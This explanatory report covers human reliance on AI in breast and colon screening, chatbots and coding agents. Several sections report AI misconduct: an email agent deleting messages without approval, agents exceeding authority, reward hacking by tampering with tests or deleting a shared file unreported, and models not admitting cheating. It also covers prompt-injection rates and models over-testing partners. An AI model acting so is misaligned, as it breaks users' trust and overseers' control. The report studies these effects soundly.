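AI changes where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists examined 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate on average with AI. They spent more time looking at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This helps if the cancer is in a flagged area but may hurt if it is elsewhere, a trade-off that *The message matters* calls the "over-reliance effect".

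The overall result depends on how often the aid fails, as it did for Skitka's students. In the example below, the aid marks 85 of 100 cancers.

| Cancers | Found without the aid | Found with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 85 that the aid marks | 65 | 76 |
| 15 that it misses | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 74 | 81 |

Readers find seven more cancers with the aid but miss four they would have found without it. If the aid missed more than about a third of all cancers, the losses would outweigh the gains. Experimenters include many cases where the aid fails so that they have enough failures to study. The AI missed 14 of 40 cancers in the eye-tracking experiment, and the tool in the 2004 study failed on 20 of 30. These results therefore show what happens when an aid fails, but they are a poor guide to its overall effect.

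The numbers in the table are invented, but the totals are close to the sensitivities in MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. It also marked suspicious areas for them. The cancer detection rates below come from an earlier stage of the trial, cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

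| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial showed that AI did not lead to substantially more cancers between screenings, but the small reduction (from 93 to 82) could be due to chance. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel is optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small,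 invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

The results don't rule out automation bias. Some of the 82 women whose cancers appeared later may have had a visible tumour that a radiologist dismissed because the AI had not marked it. The trial compared two ways of organising screening and was not designed to identify such cases.

A larger German study also found more cancers with AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use AI. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Recall rates were similar.

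The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, because some radiologists had used the AI software mainly for images it had already labelled normal, which left more of the cancers in the other group. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous.

### Correct advice that readers reject

AI can find cancers earlier only if people act on its advice. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from 50,000 women in London to test what would happen if Google's AI replaced one of the two human readers. Disputed cases went to arbitration, in which a pair of readers made the final decision, as in normal British practice. The researchers knew which women had later developed cancer. The table shows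 how many of these cancers each team flagged on the earlier mammogram.

| When the cancer was found | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between screenings | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| At the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

Arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's advantage. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a simulation with the same version of the AI had predicted 17.7 percent more detected cancers. When people arbitrated, the overall detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 compared with 7.6, not a significant difference.

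The arbitrators had good reasons to doubt the AI. When they overruled its recommendation, they were right 96 percent of the time: 2,307 of the women did not have cancer, and 93 did. The cancer's location was known in 84 of those 93 cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. After the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five possible answers.

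A radiologist also can't assume that an AI system that works well in one hospital will work well in another. The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an average accuracy of 0.89 for AI working alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But accuracy in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

England launched a much larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

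### Counting good and bad changes of mind

The same person can rely too much on an AI in some cases and too little in others, and a single measure of trust or of agreement with the AI can hide both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. In 20 of them, people made the decision in steps, typically giving an answer, seeing the AI's advice, and then giving a final answer.

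Suppose that a radiologist decides whether to recall 100 women. Her first answer is right in 75 cases, and the AI is right in 85. They are both right in 67 cases and both wrong in 7, which leaves 26 disagreements. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Disagreement | She switches to the AI's answer | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| She was wrong, the AI is right (18 cases) | 12 correct switches | 6 cases of underreliance |
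| She was right, the AI is wrong (8 cases) | 5 incorrect switches | 3 cases of correct self-reliance |

She accepts 67 percent of the good advice (12 of 18) and rejects 38 percent of the bad (3 of 8), for a final score of 67 + 12 + 3 = 82. The AI has helped her, but she can barely tell its good advice from its bad, since she switches almost as often when it is wrong (63 percent) as when it is right (67 percent).

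A colleague with the same first answers makes 9 correct switches and 1 incorrect one, so he scores 67 + 9 + 7 = 83. The two radiologists' scores are nearly the same, but she needs to question the AI more, while he needs to accept more of its good advice, half of which he rejects.

Both do better than they would alone but worse than the AI, which scores 85. To beat it, a radiologist would have to get more than 18 of the 26 disagreements right. If she got all 26 right, the team would score 93. She would fall below the 75 she scores alone only if she switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right.

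This method treats all errors as equal, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall. It also leaves out the seven cases where the radiologist and the AI were both wrong, in which the AI's agreement may have made her more confident in her mistake. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, mainly because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed their rating, they gave that reason about as often as they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. A correct switch can therefore come from looking again or from deferring to the AI.

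### Do explanations help?

Warren and colleagues recommend better explanations because people who can see why an AI gave its advice might notice when its reasoning is wrong. But earlier experiments gave mixed results, according to the summary in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). Several found little evidence that explanations affected people's willingness to trust a model. When people received too much information about how a model worked, they followed both its correct and incorrect advice more often.

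Behzad and colleagues tried telling people when an AI is likely to be wrong. They asked 272 people to guess whether others earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only its prediction, and others also learned its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or how often it was right about similar people. The researchers trained a second model on the first one's mistakes to calculate its accuracy for similar people.

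All three kinds of additional information improved people's decisions. Confidence scores and accuracy for similar people also helped them recognise when to trust the AI, and accuracy for similar people seemed to help slightly more. The researchers had chosen the examples so that this information gave a useful warning for half of the AI's errors and was misleading for the other half. A real system might warn people about fewer of its errors, and guessing incomes takes much less skill than reading mammograms.

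Most other evidence has the same weakness, since the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Explanations and other interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding explanations will make its radiologists safer. Telling them how often the AI is right about similar images seems more promising. A comparable display of the aid's confidence helped pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment.

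### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Alberdi's readers were told to look at the images first but did not have to record a decision, and they still missed many unmarked cancers.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) tested a stricter version, in which participants searched each image and answered before seeing the computer's marks. They missed fewer cancers overall than participants who saw the marks from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. They also did better than participants who could choose whether to look at the marks. But they missed 11 percent of the cancers the computer had correctly marked, compared with 6 percent for participants who saw the marks from the start. Perhaps some of those who answered first were unwilling to change their answers.

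The German software uses this approach for its warnings. If a radiologist judges an image to be normal but the AI classifies it as highly suspicious, an alert appears and shows where to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. They don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

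By contrast, the software labels more than half of all images "normal" *before* the radiologist opens them, which could encourage the kind of error that Alberdi's readers made. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these images and 30 seconds on those without a label or alert. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 images labelled normal. Those in the other group, who did not have the AI software open, found 25 among 107,164. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36.

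The difference of 16 cancers is small compared with the 204 found through alerts, and may be due to chance or differences between the groups. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women whose images the AI had labelled normal (12 per 1,000, versus 11), which would be unlikely if the label had made them careless.

Hospitals can avoid this risk by hiding the AI's opinion until people have decided. The British GEMINI study did this, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026). Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided against a recall but the AI recommended one, a panel of senior readers looked again at the areas the AI had marked. This protects the first readers from false reassurance and false alarms, but it saves them no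 work, and the panel still has to decide whether the AI is right.

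## Chatbots and software agents: trust without a known error rate

A hospital can test a mammogram AI on old images with known outcomes, but nobody can do the same for everything people ask of a chatbot. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write from huge amounts of text. The same model may translate a letter, check a contract and explain a blood test. Developers publish its scores on many standard tests, but a user can rarely work out from them how often it is right about contracts like hers.

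### One assistant, many error rates

Suppose someone gives an assistant 100 jobs a month, 25 of each kind in the table. Checking an answer takes her 3 minutes and always reveals any error, while an error she misses takes her 30 minutes to deal with later. These numbers are all invented. Checking is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 10 percent.

| Job | Correct answers | Average loss per unchecked answer | Is a 3-minute check worthwhile? |
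|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing an email | 99% | 0.3 minutes | No |
| Summarising a report | 95% | 1.5 minutes | No |
| Answering a tax question | 80% | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Finding court cases on a narrow point | 40% | 18 minutes | Yes |

The assistant is right 78.5 percent of the time overall. If she expects this rate for every job, she will check everything, which takes 300 minutes a month. If she expects 95 percent for every job, she will check nothing and lose 645 minutes to errors. Checking only the tax questions and court cases would take 195 minutes, including the time lost to errors in the other jobs. She can't get this result with a single level of trust, because she would then make the same decision about every job. A single level can also match at most one of the four success rates. She needs what Lee and See called functional specificity, but for thousands of functions instead of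 a pump and a heater.

Learning an assistant's error rate for each kind of job takes a lot of experience. Twenty correct answers in a row may seem convincing, but an assistant that is wrong 14 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of producing them. The user would need a run like this for every kind of job and would have to start again whenever the developer replaced the model.

The user also has to recognise the errors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that language models state invented facts in the same fluent, often confident language as true ones. They mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that did not exist. The assistant in the example is right about court cases 40 percent of the time, but if the user notices only one in five of the wrong ones, it will seem right 88 percent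 of the time. If she notices all its mistakes about tax, she will then believe that it is better at finding court cases than at answering tax questions.

Some people rely on a chatbot even though they know it makes mistakes. Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight computer science graduate students for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026). The students trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but were afraid of looking incompetent if they asked for help. They could use AI at two in the morning without anyone judging them. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and they rely on the students' own accounts of their habits. But if it is common, making students more sceptical of AI may not change how much they use it.

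### Uncertainty, sources and a friendly tone

Designers can have a model express uncertainty in its answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of the wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

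Like the confidence display in the icing experiment, a phrase expressing uncertainty helps only if it appears more often when the advice is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues write that current models can't express uncertainty reliably, which is a bigger obstacle than the choice of words.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that users overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when they came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

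Explanations can also do harm by making people rely more on a model's answers, whether or not the answers are correct. Kim and colleagues found this effect in an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Both cues help people who don't know the answer. They can notice when two sentences contradict each other, and they can check a source. But a wrong explanation can be consistent, and sources help only if they exist and the reader opens them. The lawyers' six court cases would have seemed like real sources to anyone who didn't look them up.

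A friendly chatbot may be less reliable, contrary to what users think. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer, more empathetic answers, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user had said they were sad. In Lee and See's terms, the models seemed more benevolent but became less competent. The researchers measured the models' errors, so the study does not show how much more people would rely on a warm model.

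### Asking for permission

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer, for example by editing files, running commands or sending email. Its user has to trust its actions as well as its answers. One safeguard is for the agent to request the user's approval before it acts.

Telling an agent to ask before acting may not be enough to stop it from acting on its own. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete, but to wait for her approval before doing anything. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction while condensing the messages to fit its working memory. It began deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from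 her phone, so she ran to her computer.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a small inbox, but that gave her little evidence of how it would do the same job on a large one. Agents have also exceeded their authority in laboratory tests. SmarterArticles reports that this happened in 19.2 percent of test runs in an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon.

Developers can build the request for permission into the software so that it doesn't depend on the model's memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user changed the settings. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study, examined millions of interactions to see how people supervised the company's agents. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced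 users did so in more than 40 percent. In the longest sessions, the time the agent worked at a stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months.

Anthropic's study also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. This suggests that they had not simply become complacent, but had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

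The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but one who has turned off these requests can only interrupt. Turns may also become longer when the agent doesn't have to wait. If each turn contained twice as much work, interrupting 9 percent of turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per unit of work than before. The experienced group also leaves out people who tried the agent, disliked it and gave up. Most importantly, the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

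### A dangerous command among the routine ones

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of permission requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests altogether. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, also write that people stop reading carefully after enough requests.

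A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are for harmless commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Moray and Inagaki likewise argued that operators who seldom look at a reliable gauge are not necessarily careless. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to include a dangerous one and see whether they approve it.

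Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on programming tasks in a test environment and knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. At some point, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", a separate automatic check that blocks risky actions without asking the user. Two of the numbers in the table (137 and 110) follow from the totals Anthropic published.

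| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. Adding the testers to auto mode would have helped very little, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

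Fatigue explains only part of this. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, so they were missing about five out of six before they had much reason to be tired. Perhaps they expected nothing dangerous, or did not understand the commands well enough to recognise the danger, and shorter sessions would not help with either problem.

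The testers also had less at stake than a programmer working on her own project, so real users may do better. Anthropic's evidence from real use is less direct. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also makes the product it tested. Even so, real users would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to match the automatic check.

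Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that it was better than constant approval requests but noted that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Users now have to decide how far to trust auto mode's check as well as the agent. The check's error rate also depends on the test. After Anthropic had improved the check, it missed 7 percent of a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

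If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. This brings back the problem Bainbridge described, because by then the user has had little recent practice at reviewing actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### What people can usefully supervise

Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Many probably rejected a plan because they wanted something else, not because it was dangerous. Only the user can judge whether a plan is what they want, whereas a program can check whether a command would delete a database. Fewer approvals can therefore mean better supervision if the user spends the time saved reviewing plans and results and something reliable checks the individual commands, but not if the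 user merely switches the requests off and nothing replaces them.

People who review an agent's high-level decisions may defer to them. For *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic asked 50 professional analysts to do a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Such work involves decisions with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went along with it 86 percent of the time.

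The analysts did not accept wrong answers in place of right ones, so this is not overreliance in the usual sense. If two methods are equally good, it makes sense to save time by accepting the agent's choice. The problem arises when many analysts use the same agent, because they may all make the same choice, and readers could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Also, the person who approves the plan did not necessarily make the decision.

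### How often do agents cheat?

An agent may appear to finish a job without doing it properly, for example by tampering with the test meant to check its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. It especially misleads users who judge an agent by whether the job seems done.

The security company Gray Swan measures how often this happens. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The table shows nine of the 20 models. Some of the figures come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

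| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

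The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Someone who has learned from one model how far to trust "AI agents" could be badly wrong about another, even one from the same developer. Claude Opus 5, for example, cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The exact order is less certain, because the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

A model that does well on one test may do badly on another, so which agent is most trustworthy depends on what the buyer wants to trust it with. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, reports that the Gemini 4 models did worse on cheating than OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models, but that two of them were the hardest to attack with prompt injection,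 with attack success rates of 2.3 and 2.5 percent. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 94.3 percent.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on who checks for it and how. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs. Of two earlier audits of the same benchmark or similar runs, one had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and the other in 3.4 percent of successful runs. In Kouremetis's test, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so a score that counted every pass would have made them look much more capable than they were.

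Stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more under some of the instructions. A model's cheating rate can therefore depend on how a user words the task.

Users can't rely on a model to disclose that it has cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated, which it defined as going outside the scope of a task or breaking an explicit rule. Most did not acknowledge it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute used another language model to search the records for cheating, and it treats its figures as minimums because this monitor can miss cases.

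Reports from everyday use don't provide an error rate either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model sorted them and rated 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many jobs went well, so the collection can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

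### When the model has to trust a tool

Language models now use other programs' output in their work, much as pilots and radiologists use automated aids. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Liu and Gao tested how models respond when the aid is wrong. Their test used 916 pairs of functions from real software, each pair made up of a version with a security flaw and its repair. The models received notes from a program that analyses code without running it, and had to judge whether the code was safe.

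Some notes falsely assured the model that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely warned that an existing check was missing. The false assurances lowered the model's detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. The false warnings never significantly lowered accuracy. A warning prompted the model to look for the check, which it usually found, but an assurance gave it no reason to look.

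The models resembled Alberdi's mammogram readers, who missed cancers that the computer had not marked. They differed from the pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false warning, perhaps because a model reviewing code loses nothing by looking again. The asymmetry held on average in a repeat with seven other models. All the tests used isolated functions in C and C++, so the finding may not apply to other kinds of work.

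Telling the models to treat the notes with suspicion did not help reliably. The most promising instruction improved results at first but failed on new examples, much as the word "Verify" had no effect on Skitka's students. Liu and Gao had more success when they had the model compare each note with the code in a separate step before giving its verdict. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

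A model can also check too much. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check or take over. Each scenario states how the partner may fail and what every action costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

The seven models made the best choice in 81 to 99 percent of decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three decisions right in 314 of the scenarios. Most of the others spent too much on safety. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test the partner, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Many other tests would have been worthless even if they were free, because no result could have changed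 the best next choice.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, which often checked its partners, also cheated more than any other model in Gray Swan's test. A model's caution toward others is evidently a poor guide to how much people can trust it.

In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of how reliable the partner was, given what had happened so far. This corrected some mistakes but caused new ones, so knowing the error rate did not always make a model rely on its partner sensibly.

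## Offloading thinking to AI: effects on skill, confidence and reliance

A programmer who has an agent write her code doesn't practice writing it herself. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators, and the pilots Casner studied struggled to navigate without the computer that normally did it for them. If the programmer also comes to doubt that she can manage without the agent, using it will make her more likely to use it again.

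### Choosing what to offload

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note, a device or an AI, to reduce mental work. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, count even simple actions as offloading, such as tilting one's head to view a rotated picture. They argue that people offload more when a task would otherwise demand more mental effort. According to the key points listed in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, people also consider how well they would do unaided, and can misjudge this.

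In experiments published in 2020, Sam Gilbert and colleagues tested how people make this choice. Participants could earn the full reward for each item they remembered unaided, or a smaller reward for each one they remembered with reminders. In a hypothetical example, a participant remembers 6 of 10 items unaided and all 10 with reminders, and the full reward is 10 points per item. She would earn 60 points unaided, so she should use reminders only if she earns more than 6 points per item with them.

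People used reminders more often than was best for their earnings, especially if they underrated their own memory. When the researchers changed people's confidence through feedback and the difficulty of practice trials, reminder use changed too. Underconfidence did not fully explain the preference for reminders, so a wish to avoid effort may also have contributed.

People who store information elsewhere may stop checking it against their own memory. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers secretly added information to participants' external records. Participants rarely noticed, and often came to remember the added information as real.

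Using GPS may weaken people's spatial memory over time. In a 2020 study of 50 regular drivers, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they navigated a virtual environment without it. Thirteen of the drivers returned three years later, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime showed a steeper decline. Heavier users did not think they had a worse sense of direction, which makes it less likely that they used GPS because they were poor navigators. But the researchers did not assign drivers to use or avoid GPS, and the follow-up was very small.

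### The proposed loop

The worry about AI is that offloading could feed on itself. The argument has three premises:

1. Offloading a task to AI reduces a person's practice at it.
2. Less practice lowers the person's skill or self-confidence.
3. Lower self-confidence makes the person rely on AI more, even if their trust in it stays the same.

The last premise follows from Lee and Moray's finding that operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. Suppose a programmer rates her trust in an AI at 6 and her self-confidence at 7, so she usually writes her own code. During several months of tight deadlines she uses the AI anyway, and her self-confidence falls to 5. She now prefers the AI even when she has plenty of time, though a questionnaire about her trust in AI would show no change.

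The loop depends on people noticing that their skill has declined. If the programmer loses skill but still rates herself at 7, she will go back to writing her own code when the deadlines pass, and may recover the skill. In the meantime, she may be too confident that she can catch the AI's mistakes.

### What people practise less

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed software developers about how their work differed with and without AI. They said that with AI they searched documentation and forums much less, and stepped through code line by line with a debugger less. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported writing original code, fixing bugs and solving hard problems independently about as often as they did without AI.

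These answers support the first premise only for some parts of the job. They may also hide a change within an activity, since a developer who has AI find a bug might still count it as a bug she fixed. Programmers who want to know what practice they are losing would need to record which steps they do themselves.

The evidence is stronger among students. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviews an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with an AI assistant. In about 47 percent of them, students gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Fan also describes Rismanchian and colleagues' study of 3.2 million interactions with an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could help with. Their results on later supervised tests fell, while their unsupervised results rose.

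### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the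 tool.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four clinics, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

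The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Each did, on average, only about 39 of the AI-assisted examinations in the table, and they kept working without AI on other days. They are unlikely to have lost much skill so quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors' attention changed more than their ability, and they might recover their attention sooner than they would a lost skill.

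The study was observational, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors took.

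Chance may also explain part of the fall. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand saw the largest declines, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by luck. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which is not a significant change.

The examinations done with AI are a further reason for doubt. Earlier trials had found that such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas slightly less often with AI than they had before it was introduced. Detection both with and without AI could have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had become less careful whether the tool was on or off. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

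*Augmentation or erosion* also lists changes over time, changes in the patients and changes in the season as possible explanations. Its search found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine only in this study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

If AI did cause the drop, many trials have overstated the benefit of AI. A trial that compared only the two later groups in Poland would find that AI raised detection by 3 percentage points, although both groups were below the original rate.

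### Norway and Japan

Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
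|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. After Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, almost none of the inexperienced doctors' gain remained. The unadjusted results overstate how much they kept, because three of those with lower detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase.

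The Norwegian study could have missed a decline in how often doctors found very small growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so doctors there may mainly have missed less serious ones.

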